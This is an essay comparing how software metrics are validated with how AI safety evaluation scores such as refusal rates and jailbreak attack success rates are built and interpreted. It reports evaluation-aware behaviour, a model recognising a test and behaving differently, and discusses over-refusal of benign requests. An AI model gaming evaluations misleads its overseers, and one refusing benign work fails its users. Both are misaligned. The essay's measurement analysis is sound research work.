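# Validated and unvalidated measures: what software metrics suggest about AI safety evaluation suites

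## What software metrics and AI safety metrics are

A software metric is a rule that assigns a number to a piece of software, such as how many lines a file has or how many other parts of a program a given part depends on. An AI safety metric assigns a number to a model's behaviour, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. Software engineers have worked with their metrics for about half a century, while safety metrics for language models are only a few years old, but both fields have a great many metrics, and nobody has shown what many of them are useful for.

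The software numbers come from static analysis tools, programs that examine source code without running it and report metrics or warnings about possible faults. *Do internal software quality tools measure validated metrics?* (Nilson, Antinyan and Gren, 2019) examined six such tools. Each offered between 12 and 102 metrics, and published studies supported at most six of them in any one tool. An engineer can see dozens of figures on a dashboard without learning which ones anyone has checked against later faults. AI developers publish similar numbers of figures in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic released in June 2026, is 319 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card covers policy violations, user wellbeing, child safety, bias and resistance to attack, among other topics.

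### Measuring code

The simplest software metric is lines of code (LOC), a count of the lines in a program. In the 1970s some companies used it to keep programs manageable, and IBM, for example, capped a module at 50 lines. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, pointed out that 50 lines can hold 25 IF statements in a row, which gives up to 33.5 million different paths through the program, far more than anyone will test. He proposed to measure the branching instead. Draw the program as a graph, with a node for each block of code that runs straight through and an edge for each possible jump between blocks. With *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* separate connected parts, the cyclomatic complexity is

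v = e − n + 2p

For a single routine, *p* is 1, and the formula reduces to the number of conditions plus one. A compound condition ("if A and B") counts as two. McCabe's 50-line program scores 26, while a 50-line program with no branches scores 1. Adding statements that don't branch leaves the score unchanged. McCabe had programmers split or redo most modules that scored above 10, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical".

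Object-oriented programs need further metrics, because their basic unit is the class: a bundle of stored data (instance variables) and the procedures that work on the data (methods). A class can also inherit data and methods from a parent class. In 1991 Chidamber and Kemerer, in *Towards a Metrics Suite for Object Oriented Design*, proposed six metrics for classes, which most later research on the subject takes as its starting point. Two of them are simple counts, of a class's methods (weighted by complexity if the user wishes) and of its direct subclasses. The other four appear in the table below, with values for this small class:

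```java
class Account extends Product {
    private int balance;
    private String owner;

    void deposit(int amount) {
        balance = balance + amount;
    }

    void withdraw(int amount, Limits limits) {
        if (amount > 0 && amount <= balance) {
            if (amount > limits.daily()) {
                limits.report(amount);
            }
            balance = balance - amount;
        }
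    }

    void rename(String name) {
        owner = name;
    }
}
```

| Metric | What it counts | Value for Account |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code (LOC) | Lines of source text, here without blank lines | 18 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Conditions in a method, plus one | 4 for withdraw, 1 for each other method |
| Coupling between objects (CBO) | Other classes whose methods or variables the class uses, inheritance aside | 1 (Limits) |
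| Response for a class (RFC) | The class's own methods plus the methods they call | 5 |
| Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) | Steps from the class up to the topmost ancestor | 1, if Product has no parent |
| Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) | Pairs of methods that share no instance variable, minus pairs that share one, never below 0 | 1 |

The method withdraw contains three conditions (the amount is positive, the balance covers it, and the amount exceeds the daily limit), so its cyclomatic complexity is 3 + 1 = 4. Its control-flow graph has six blocks and eight jumps, which also gives 8 − 6 + 2 = 4.

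The table gives the LCOM rule used in *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators* (Basili, Briand and Melo, 1995), which differs from the one in Chidamber and Kemerer's original paper. Three methods make three pairs. Deposit and withdraw share the variable balance, but rename uses only owner. Two pairs therefore share no variable and one pair does, so LCOM is 2 − 1 = 1. Adding a fourth method that only returns the balance makes six pairs, three with a shared variable and three without, and LCOM drops to 0, the best possible value. Yet rename is as unrelated to the rest of the class as before. Basili and colleagues saw something similar in practice. The median LCOM of their 180 classes was 0, and they suspected that the floor at zero kept the metric from distinguishing between classes.

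All six metrics describe internal attributes, which Meneely, Smith and Williams, in *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*, define as attributes that the product itself exhibits, such as size. External attributes depend on how the system behaves. Their example is reliability, and researchers usually add the number of faults and maintenance effort. People want low coupling mainly because they expect loosely coupled classes to break less often or take less effort to change, and that expectation needs separate evidence.

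### How a safety score comes about

Unlike a software metric computed from source code, a safety score requires running the model. The evaluator gives the model a prompt set, which is a fixed list of requests, under particular settings. These include any standing instructions and the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is. A scorer turns each response into a judgment, and an aggregation rule combines the judgments into one number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the scorer as a function J that returns 1 or 0 for a response to a given prompt. Evaluators use J in place of what they want to know, which the paper calls s and defines as the verdict that an ideal expert would reach by applying the intended definition of bad behaviour.

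The scorer can be a person, but at scale it is usually another AI model. For GPT-5, OpenAI had grading models check each output against its usage policy and reported the pass rate as "not_unsafe". Harmfulness is hard to measure directly, so some such stand-in is hard to avoid. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the choice of scorer matters. They took five benchmarks (each a prompt set with its own scorer) that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, collected responses from 13 open models, and ran every scorer on the same responses. On responses to the prompts in one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer labelled 97% unsafe, while the scorer from another, JailbreakBench, labelled about 12% unsafe. The figures differ because the ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that looks like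 an answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details.

Two scores recur in nearly every safety report. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which, in the scorer's judgment, someone got the model to misbehave. Suppose an evaluator sends a model ten harmful requests, five times each:

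| Prompts | First try | Four more tries | Refused at first | Success on first try | Success on any try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refusal | Refusal every time | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Refusal | Harmful content at least once | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Only the number of a support line | The same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Harmful content | The same | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 in all | | | 7 (70%) | 2 (20%) | 4 (40%) |

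The refusal rate is 70%, and the attack success rate is 20% or 40% depending on the aggregation rule. The first-try attack success rate becomes 30% if the scorer counts every non-refusal as a success. The gap between the two aggregation rules can be very large. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

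The support-line row is based on a real case. *Narration-of-Thought*, a 2026 paper on ethical reasoning in language models, used 100 unsafe prompts and an automatic classifier that sorted responses into refusing, hedging and engaging. Anthropic's models often steered the user towards help without formally refusing, and the classifier labelled these responses as engaging. The models therefore had low refusal rates, although *Narration-of-Thought* reports that the responses did not comply with the harmful requests.

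A refusal rate also can't be interpreted without knowing the prompts. The test suite *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to blow up a balloon, and a high refusal rate on those is a fault. It also contains 200 unsafe requests that a model should refuse. Both kinds are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the unsafe requests. Later benchmarks often include both, such as the one in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), which has 580 safe and unsafe prompts sorted by type. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both harmless responses to harmful requests and "over-refusal" of benign ones.

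The distinction between internal and external attributes applies only loosely to AI. A safety score describes behaviour, so it is not internal in the sense that coupling is. But it describes behaviour only on test prompts, and the external attribute people care about is harm in use.

### Reliability and validity

Cohesion in software and harmlessness in AI are both constructs, attributes that people want to measure but cannot observe directly. Measurement theory, which both fields borrow from the social sciences, has separate names for the ways a metric can fail to measure its construct.

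Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Software tools can disagree even on depth of inheritance, a simple count of the steps up a class's family tree. In *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026) computed it with three tools on some 1,300 classes of the Apache Maven project. The values from one tool, Designite, correlated at only 0.27 and 0.33 with those from the other two. Arif and colleagues did not trace the cause, but remarked that "something seems wrong here". Safety scorers can disagree just as badly. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of jailbreaks (rewordings that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse). In that study, a rule-based scorer found an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet,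 two older Anthropic models, while an AI scorer found 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

A metric can be perfectly reliable and still worthless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Every scorer would agree, but the score would have nothing to do with safety. It would lack construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. Researchers usually assess construct validity through correlations. Metrics of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity), and a metric should not track a different construct more closely than its own (discriminant validity).

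LCOM does poorly on both counts. Arif and colleagues note that two of its variants, LCOM2 (the pair-counting rule above) and LCOM5, do not correlate strongly, although both are named for cohesion. In their analysis, LCOM2 grouped with the size metrics.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 AI models separately for each category of harm. For fraud, the rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.842, slightly above the 0.813 between fraud and other harms within a single benchmark. The first figure should be higher if the benchmarks measure fraud specifically. For privacy, however, the figures were 0.290 and 0.685, so a model's rank depended more on which benchmark the evaluator picked than on anything the benchmarks had in common about privacy. The sample is small and the researchers call the analysis exploratory, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to noise.

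Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome that matters. Basili and colleagues had eight teams of students write the same video-rental system in C++, extracted the metrics from the code, and then had experienced professionals test it. Coupling, response for a class and depth of inheritance were each statistically significantly associated with whether the testers found a fault in a class. Coupling alone was a weak predictor (an R² of 0.068, where 1 would be perfect prediction), so a manager could use it to decide where to test harder but not to identify the faulty classes.

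AI developers sometimes present a score as a forecast. OpenAI used conversations with an earlier model to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. This estimate can be checked against later traffic. By contrast, the main safety scores for GPT-5.6 come from a test that OpenAI built from cases its existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test might still correctly rank models by how much harm they later cause, but that claim would need separate evidence.

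A metric is validated for a stated use when independent studies support that use, so calling a metric "validated" without naming the use is incomplete. Nilson and colleagues, for example, accept that lines of code can help estimate maintenance effort but reject the measure as a guide to improving code, because programmers cannot remove defects by leaving out lines the program needs.

Both fields put numbers on things nobody can see directly, using counting rules that people chose, and people use the results to decide what to test or whether to release. Programmers may well adjust their habits to a metric, as McCabe's did once 10 was the limit, but measuring a piece of code does not change its cyclomatic complexity. A language model, however, may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on the model's reasoning about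 how it will be graded.

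## How software engineers test whether a metric is valid

An engineer can test a software metric by computing it on a finished program and comparing the values with the problems that appear later. Researchers have largely settled on a procedure for this comparison, but they have never agreed on how much it proves, and some think it tests the wrong thing.

### The steps of a validation study

A study by Basili and colleagues, in which eight student teams each wrote the same video-rental system, illustrates most of the steps.

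The analyst first states what attribute the metric is meant to measure and how the metric will be used. Briand, El Emam and Morasca (1995), in *Theoretical and Empirical Validation of Software Product Measures*, recommend writing this goal in five parts: the object of study (such as C++ classes), the purpose (such as prediction), the quality of interest (such as how likely testers are to find a defect), the viewpoint (such as the designer's) and the environment (such as one company's systems in one application domain). The goal includes the environment because a result from one company may not hold at another.

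The analyst should also say in advance why the metric ought to be related to the outcome. El Emam (2000), in *A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics*, gives the usual theory that properties such as coupling add to developers' mental burden, which leads to faults. He expects the relationship to be weak because tight schedules and illness cause faults too. Basili and colleagues stated a similar assumption for each of the six Chidamber and Kemerer metrics. For example, they assumed that a class deep in the inheritance tree would have more faults because it inherits many definitions. Stating the hypothesis early helps guard against chance results. An analyst who tests 100 metrics unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five to pass, and almost any of those five will be easy to explain in hindsight.

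The next step is to define exactly how to calculate the metric. Even a person's height needs a measuring protocol (from the feet to the head, without a raised arm), and software metrics leave far more open. Chidamber and Kemerer, for example, did not specify how to compute the complexity weights in their count of methods. Basili and colleagues gave every method the same weight and left out inherited methods and a C++ construct called a friend operator. Other researchers had pointed out that there are several ways to count the methods of a C++ class. Basili and colleagues replied that each way is a different metric and needs its own validation.

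The outcome is harder to choose. Customers care about failures in use, but those appear late in a project, when knowing about them helps the developers least. El Emam lists three outcomes that researchers have used to identify risky components: any fault found in testing, any fault found in operation, and faults that are expensive to correct. Basili and colleagues used the first. The testers followed similar plans for all eight systems, and a report form linked each defect to the classes that the students had to change. The study can therefore support a claim about where testers will find faults, but not about whether the same classes would have failed in a real video shop.

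The analyst has to compute the metrics from the code as it stood before anyone repaired it. Basili and colleagues used the programs as the students delivered them for testing, and the testers then found at least one fault in 58 of the 180 classes.

Then the analyst tests the association. The outcome here has only two values, fault or no fault, so Basili and colleagues used logistic regression. For a single metric *X*, the model is

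log(π / (1 − π)) = C₀ + C₁X

where π is the probability that testers find a fault in the class, and the ratio π / (1 − π) is the odds of a fault. For coupling, the estimate of C₁ was about 0.14. Each further class that a class depends on therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by e^0.14, or about 1.15, and ten further classes multiply them by about four. Analysts now also control for class size, because a large class tends to have more of everything, faults included.

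Depth of inheritance, response for a class and coupling were all associated with faults as predicted. The number of methods narrowly missed the usual significance threshold across all classes (p = 0.06) but was clearly associated with faults among classes that the students had written from scratch or modified heavily. Classes with more direct subclasses had fewer faults, a strong association in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Basili and colleagues attributed this to reuse, since the classes that students had reused unchanged tended to have many subclasses. LCOM, the cohesion metric, had no significant association with faults in any group of classes. The researchers concluded that the other five metrics appeared useful.

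They also combined four of the metrics in one model and compared it with a model built from ordinary code metrics, such as the depth of nested statements and the number of function calls. A manager who inspected only the classes that each model flagged would have covered the following:

| Model | Classes to inspect, of 180 | Faulty classes among them, of 58 | Faults in those classes, of 268 |
|---|---|---|---|
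| Design metrics | 80 | 48 | 250 |
| Code metrics | 112 | 51 | 231 |

Covering 93% of the faults by inspecting 44% of the classes would save a lot of work, but these figures make the design metrics look better than they are. The first model also used information about how much of each class the students had reused, and the second did not. Basili and colleagues also fitted both models to the same 180 classes that they then sorted, and a model nearly always does better on the data it was fitted to than on a new system.

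The last step is to repeat the study on another project. Briand and Wüst, in *Investigating Quality Factors in Object-Oriented Designs*, repeated on an industrial system a study of coupling, cohesion and faults that researchers had first done on university systems. Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, repeated an experiment on code metrics and understanding in a different country with different participants. In El Emam's account, even repeated studies cannot prove a metric valid. They can only fail to show that it is invalid, and confidence grows as such failures accumulate. He also notes that many organisations adopt metrics before convincing evidence exists, and that researchers need these early adopters because without them there would be little data for validation studies.

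### Schneidewind's six criteria

A single significant correlation is a low bar. In 1992 Norman Schneidewind of the Naval Postgraduate School set out a more demanding list in *Methodology For Validating Software Metrics*. Each of his six criteria relates a metric to a quality factor, meaning an outcome such as the number of faults in a component:

- Association: the metric has a linear correlation with the quality factor.
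- Consistency: ranking components by the metric puts them in the same order as ranking them by the quality factor.
- Discriminative power: some critical value of the metric separates high-quality components from low-quality ones.
- Tracking: when a component's quality factor changes over time, the metric changes with it.
- Predictability: the metric forecasts the quality factor with acceptable accuracy.
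- Repeatability: the metric passes on several projects, or throughout the life of one project.

Different uses of a metric require different criteria from the list. A team that only wants to know which files to inspect first needs only consistency. Using McCabe's limit of 10 on cyclomatic complexity requires discriminative power at that value. Basili and colleagues established association for most of their metrics and, within one data set, some ability to separate faulty classes from the rest. They could not test tracking because they measured each class once.

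Tracking comes closest to answering the programmer's question of whether improving the number will improve the code, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other. Meneely and colleagues suggest that a failure of tracking can at least rule causation out. Their example is the claim that low test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) causes faults. They think one could refute it by showing that fixing a fault leaves coverage unchanged. That conclusion seems hasty, because poor tests could let a fault through, and repairing the fault afterwards would not improve the tests.

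In *Integration of Software Metrics with Quality and Reliability*, Schneidewind (1997) later applied discriminative power to the flight software of the Space Shuttle. He had 13 metrics for 1,397 modules, and his quality factor was each module's number of discrepancy reports, which record deviations from the requirements. He looked for critical values in one random sample of modules. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of the modules without reports have 30 comments or fewer, but only 35% of the modules with reports do. At 30 comments, the gap between the two groups is 45 percentage points. The critical value is the number of comments at which this gap is widest, and modules above it get extra attention in inspection and testing.

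Schneidewind then applied the critical values to three further samples that he hadn't used to choose them, which makes this a fairer test of prediction than sorting the same classes twice. But all four samples came from the same program, so the test provides little evidence of repeatability, and he warns that critical values can depend heavily on the project. Surprisingly, the number of comments and the number of statements, used together, indicated quality better than the complexity metrics did.

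### Whether a good predictor is a valid measure

Modules with more comments may have more faults because programmers comment more on difficult code, or because long modules have more of both. Hardly anyone believes that the comments cause the faults. The explanation doesn't matter for Schneidewind's purpose, as long as the comment count identifies the fault-prone modules.

Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton (1995) argue in *Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation* that validating a measure takes more than finding correlations, and that it is different from validating a predictive model. The comment count's success on the Shuttle modules is evidence that it can predict, but doesn't show which attribute it measures, beyond the number of comments. A measure can also be valid without predicting faults. For example, a tape measure gives a programmer's height correctly, even though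 height doesn't predict faults. Fenton later made the same point about software, arguing that a valid metric may be inherently poor at predicting quality.

What they wanted first was the representation condition, which comes from measurement theory. The numbers have to preserve the relations that people observe between the things they measure. Take a relation *R* between two objects ("is taller than"), a relation *S* between two numbers ("is greater than") and a measure μ. The condition is that, for any objects *a* and *b*,

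R(a, b) if and only if S(μ(a), μ(b))

A valid measure of height must give Ann a greater number than Bob if and only if Ann is taller. If two objects can also be joined, some operation on their numbers must give the number for the joined object. Lines of code meets both requirements as a measure of length, because the longer program has the higher count and the count for two programs placed end to end is the sum of their counts.

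LCOM works less well as a measure of cohesion, because adding one method gave the Account class a perfect score even though rename was still unrelated to the rest of the class. An engineer could find this defect without collecting any fault reports.

However, the condition depends on how well people agree about the attribute. Everyone can tell which of two programs is longer, but it is much less certain that they can tell which is more complex. Kitchenham and colleagues proposed experiments to find out whether people agree about complexity.

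In 1988, Elaine Weyuker took another approach. She listed nine properties that a complexity measure should have, so that anyone could check a metric against them by reasoning alone. Eight of them appear below, as Meneely and colleagues define them, applied to cyclomatic complexity. The ninth concerns how the score grows when pieces of code are joined.

| Property | Does cyclomatic complexity have it? |
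|---|---|
| Some programs get different scores | Yes |
| Only finitely many programs share any one score | No: programs of any length score 1 if they have no branches |
| Two different programs can share a score | Yes |
| Two programs that do the same job can get different scores | Yes |
| No part scores higher than the whole program | Yes |
| Renaming variables leaves the score unchanged | Yes |
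| Changing the order of statements can change the score | No: the number of conditions stays the same |
| The score of a combination can depend on how its parts interact | No: the conditions just add up |

Cyclomatic complexity lacks three of the eight properties. Some researchers counted this against the metric, and others counted it against the list. Fenton argued that Weyuker had mixed incompatible views of complexity. For instance, the rule that a part can never be more complex than the whole holds if complexity means length. The rule is doubtful if complexity means difficulty of understanding, because a second piece of code sometimes makes the first one clear. Fenton added that the properties were at best necessary, so a metric could have all nine and still measure something other than complexity.

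Kitchenham and colleagues rejected several of Weyuker's properties. They thought the property about the order of statements confused a program's correctness with its structural complexity. More generally, they objected that the definition of a valid measure should not dictate its scale, which in their view the properties about parts, growth and interaction did. A nominal scale only sorts things into classes, an ordinal scale ranks them, and an interval scale also gives meaning to the distance between two values. A rule about which score is greater, for example, does not apply to a measure that only sorts programs into kinds.

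Weyuker and four co-authors replied in *Comments on "Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation"* (Morasca, Briand and colleagues, 1997). They argued that properties that constrain the scale should not be forbidden, and that Kitchenham and colleagues had misinterpreted Weyuker's properties. The two sides disagreed partly because Weyuker had offered her properties as desirable, while Kitchenham and colleagues treated them as necessary, which would let a single bad property wrongly disqualify a metric.

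Briand and colleagues took a position between the two camps that seems the most sensible. They require a metric to measure the attribute it is named for and to be related to some external attribute worth caring about. The first requirement must be met first, because nobody can test a theory about coupling with a number that doesn't measure coupling. But they also doubt that an attribute is worth measuring if no theory connects it to anything else. This order is stricter than necessary for a manager who only wants a warning of problems, but it matters once someone uses the metric's name to decide what to change, for example by telling programmers to make their classes more cohesive because LCOM is high.

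### Forty-seven criteria, none of them sufficient

Meneely and colleagues tried to collect every criterion that researchers had proposed for validating software metrics. They screened 2,288 search results by title, abstract and full text, followed up the references of the remaining papers, and ended with 20 papers. These papers, most of them published between 1987 and 1995, contained 47 distinct criteria, some of which contradict each other.

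A criterion is necessary if every metric that fails it is invalid, and sufficient if every metric that passes it is valid. Researchers proposed many criteria as necessary and others as merely desirable, but according to Meneely and colleagues, "nobody presents sufficient criteria". Briand and colleagues read Schneidewind as implying that his six criteria were sufficient, and most of the disagreement with him was about that implication. Nobody in the 20 papers seemed to think any of the six was wrong. Anyone listing validated metrics therefore has to choose the criteria too, and two careful people could draw up different lists from the same evidence.

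Meneely and colleagues trace the disagreement to two views of what metrics are for. In the goal-driven view, a metric is meant to help people assess, predict or improve software. Its definition can be rough if using it leads to better decisions. Results apply only to projects like the one that produced them, and validation has to continue as projects change. In the theory-driven view, a metric is meant to help people understand software, so it needs a general definition and a sound theory. A metric that violates the representation condition should not be studied further, however well it predicts.

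Basili and colleagues expected classes with many subclasses to have more faults, but found that they had fewer. Someone with the theory-driven view would say that the hypothesis failed. Someone with the goal-driven view can put the metric into the model with its sign reversed, which is in effect what Basili and colleagues did when they counted it among the five useful metrics. This is risky in practice because they suggested that reuse explained the result. In a company where classes with many subclasses are new code, the reversed sign could lead testers to focus on the wrong classes.

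Few researchers hold either view in its pure form, and Meneely and colleagues describe the two as ends of a spectrum. They advise choosing the criteria that confirm that a metric suits its intended use, which puts them nearer the goal-driven end.

### 121 metrics and one attribute

Faults are a convenient outcome because testers can count them. Many metrics, however, are popular because they are supposed to show how hard code is to understand. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, using 121 metrics. Of these, 105 described the code, including lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and several measures of readability. Another 11 described the documentation, and 5 described the developer or how widely other programmers use the libraries the code calls.

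Code can be readable without being understandable. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of a four-line snippet that fetches a browser cookie. Its clear names make it easy to read, but a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call might return nothing or cause an error.

The study used 50 Java methods, five from each of ten well-known systems, chosen to differ as much as possible on the metrics. The 63 participants included 38 bachelor's students and 13 professional developers. Each received up to eight methods and could browse the surrounding code and the web. For each method, participants clicked a button to say either that they had understood it or that they could not. Those who claimed to understand it then answered three questions without seeing the code: what a name in it meant, what a call to another part of the same system did, and why the method used some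 external component. The study collected 444 evaluations.

From these, Scalabrino and colleagues computed several versions of the outcome, among them the participant's own claim to have understood, the time taken, and the share of correct answers. One version combined the last two:

timed understanding = share correct × (1 − time taken / longest time for that method)

A participant who answered two of three questions correctly in half the longest time would score 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.33. Using several outcomes was sensible because a metric that failed on one might have passed on another.

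The researchers dropped metrics that largely duplicated others, which left 73. They measured association with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of evaluations that the metric and the outcome put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Of the 73 metrics, 51 had no correlation as large as 0.1 with any outcome. The strongest correlations were about 0.16 in size. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.16 means that the two orders agree for 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. One of the strongest correlations had an unexpected sign. Participants answered fewer questions correctly about methods with higher textual coherence, a readability metric, although higher coherence should have helped them.

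Even the weak correlations are doubtful. In an earlier version of the study, with 324 evaluations by 46 developers, ten metrics correlated slightly with the time taken, but with 444 evaluations only one did. The correlations that disappeared were probably due to chance, which is a risk when testing many metrics at once. Each code metric also has only one value per method, so the study has only 50 values per metric, no matter how many people evaluated the methods.

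Combining the metrics helped somewhat, but the best model was still wrong in 33% of cases when predicting whether a participant would answer at least two of the three questions correctly. Models that predicted the share of correct answers were off by 0.29 on average, or almost one of the three questions. Scalabrino and colleagues judged such predictions too poor to use in practice.

The metrics may be better than they looked in this study. The researchers used only methods of 30 to 70 lines, to avoid trivial and impossible ones, and this narrow range makes it harder for any measure of size to show an effect. Most participants were students, and each spent minutes on a method where a maintainer might spend a day. But people most often use these metrics to compare ordinary methods of moderate length, which the study did cover, and the metrics gave almost no help there.

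Basili and colleagues tested metrics of whole classes against faults, while Scalabrino and colleagues tested metrics of single methods against understanding, so their results don't contradict each other. But the Scalabrino result does weaken the usual explanation for why such metrics predict faults, which is that complicated code takes more mental effort and so leads programmers to make mistakes. If that were right, we would expect complexity metrics to be related to understanding at least as closely as to faults. Scalabrino and colleagues didn't measure coupling or depth of inheritance, so the explanation may still hold for those two.

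Part of the problem may be the attribute itself, understandability. The share of correct answers varied slightly more between people evaluating the same method than between methods evaluated by the same person. In follow-up interviews, four of five experienced developers failed to understand the method that participants had understood least, yet two of the five called it understandable. If people can't agree on which of two methods is easier to understand, there is no order for a metric to preserve, so no metric computed from the code alone can meet the representation condition. Scalabrino and colleagues propose measuring what each developer already knows about the libraries and design patterns in the code, which a static analysis tool can't read from the source.

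## How few of the metrics in static analysis tools have been validated

Nilson and two colleagues, who all worked at Volvo Cars, wanted to know how many of the metrics in static analysis tools were supported by research, and found that nobody had checked.

They first searched five digital libraries and search engines and found 567 papers, many of them from fields such as medicine and chemistry, where "validation" and "metrics" are also common words. They kept 292 papers, which together tested 30 metrics, and accepted 12 of those metrics. They then found about 130 tools through a web search and cut these to six by requiring, among other things, a free or trial version, a manual, support for at least two programming languages and at least one accepted metric.

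| Tool | Metrics offered | Accepted metrics | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-C | 66 | 1 | Nesting depth |
| Understand | 102 | 6 | Fan-in, fan-out, depth of inheritance, response for a class, coupling between objects, lack of cohesion |
| CPPDepend | 40 | 2 | Depth of inheritance, lack of cohesion |
| SonarQube | 59 | 0 | None |
| Eclipse Metrics | 28 | 2 | Depth of inheritance, lack of cohesion |
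| SourceMonitor | 12 | 2 | Depth of inheritance, nesting depth |
| Total | 307 | 13 | |

Nesting depth is the number of control structures, such as loops and conditions, that sit inside one another. Fan-in is the number of functions that call a given function, and fan-out is the number of functions it calls.

Thirteen of 307 is about 4%. Both numbers include a metric once for each tool that offers it, so this is a share of entries on the tools' lists, not of distinct metrics. Depth of inheritance accounts for four of the 13. Without the repeats, the tools offered only six of the 12 accepted metrics (the list of 12 treats fan-in and fan-out as one). The other six, all measures of cohesion, appeared in no tool under their own names.

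Even 13 is a generous count. The researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a metric that a tool listed under a different name followed the published definition, but they counted it anyway because they had found so few. By their own rules, they should have left SonarQube out of the sample, since it had no accepted metric.

### Why lines of code didn't qualify

Nilson and colleagues required a metric to show a "tangible" correlation with an external attribute, such as faults or maintainability, consistently across studies. They also required that programmers be able to improve the code by changing the metric.

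Lines of code and cyclomatic complexity both correlate with faults and with maintainability, but they fail the second requirement. A program needs most of its conditions to do its job, just as it needs most of its lines. The withdraw method from the Account class shows the difference between a metric that programmers can change and one that they mostly can't. In the original, one condition sits inside another. A programmer could rewrite it like this:

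```java
void withdraw(int amount, Limits limits) {
    if (amount <= 0 || amount > balance) {
        return;
    }
    if (amount > limits.daily()) {
        limits.report(amount);
    }
    balance = balance - amount;
}
```

The method does what it did before. Its nesting depth has fallen from 2 to 1, but its cyclomatic complexity is still 4 because the bank needs all three checks. Splitting the method in two, as McCabe's programmers did with their modules, would give each half a lower score, but the whole program would contain just as many conditions.

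The second requirement makes sense for a team that wants advice on improving its code, but it's irrelevant to a team that wants to know where to test, for which the rejected metrics work well. A more lenient count would still be low. Even if all six tools offered both lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, adding them would bring the total to 25 of 307, or about 8%.

Showing that programmers can change a metric is also much easier than showing that the change helps. The Account class, for example, got a better LCOM score without becoming more cohesive. Advising programmers to lower a metric requires evidence that lowering it causes an improvement, which even Schneidewind's tracking criterion doesn't provide. Nilson and colleagues acknowledge that correlation is not causation, but assume a possible causal link on the grounds that it gives practitioners somewhere to start.

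### How solid the twelve are

Nilson and colleagues call their 12 metrics "somehow validated", and the hedge is appropriate. They dropped any metric with mixed results across papers. This rule favours metrics that hardly anyone has studied, since a metric with a single favourable paper can't have mixed results. One of the 12, the cohesion metric LCOM4, has only one paper in their table, although they write that two or more papers support every accepted metric.

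Seven of the 12 are measures of cohesion: LCOM, four numbered variants of it, and two called tight and loose class cohesion. All seven are meant to measure the same attribute, so they hardly count as seven separate successes. LCOM's inclusion is surprising because Basili and colleagues, whose study Nilson and colleagues cite, found no significant association between LCOM and faults. That makes it hard to see how the evidence could count as consistent.

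Nilson and colleagues also cite a 2015 review by Jabangwe and colleagues, who found the strongest links to reliability and maintainability for four metrics: lines of code, methods weighted by cyclomatic complexity, response for a class, and coupling between objects. Only the last two are among the 12, and none of the four is a cohesion metric. The second requirement explains why lines of code is missing from the 12, but not why cohesion does so much better in Nilson and colleagues' reading of the literature than in Jabangwe and colleagues'.

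The selection would be hard to reproduce from the published table. The paper counts for the 30 metrics add up to 102, and papers that tested several metrics are counted more than once, so at least 190 of the 292 papers are unaccounted for. The search probably also missed some metrics. The 30 include none of Halstead's measures from the 1970s, which count the operators and operands in a program, although other researchers have tested these measures against human understanding.

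These problems seriously limit the list of 12 as a guide, but they do much less to weaken the finding that the tools offer far more metrics than researchers have tested. Understand alone had 102 metrics, more than three times the 30 that Nilson and colleagues found in the literature. Even if all 30 had passed and Understand had offered every one, 72 of its metrics would still have had no supporting study. The search would have to have missed a great deal of research for this finding to be wrong.

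### Why the tools report so many

Once a tool has parsed a program, producing another count takes almost no extra computation. Customers also use different languages and have different questions, and a buyer comparing two products may well prefer the one with the longer list of metrics. Nilson and colleagues remark that the tools offer metrics "as though every additional metric provides some value".

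SonarQube's list has grown since their study. Sonar's *Understanding measures and metrics*, the documentation for SonarQube Server 2026.5, defines 121 metrics, and none of the 12 is among them. But the 121 metrics cover far fewer separate ideas, because 43 repeat another metric for recently changed code only, and others have two versions, one for each of SonarQube's schemes for rating how severe a problem is.

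Some of the entries build on others. SonarQube assigns a repair time in minutes to each problem that it finds, and adds these up into "technical debt". It then divides the total by an estimate of what the code cost to write, by default 30 minutes per line. In Sonar's example, a project has 122,563 minutes of debt and 63,987 lines:

122,563 / (30 × 63,987) ≈ 6.4%

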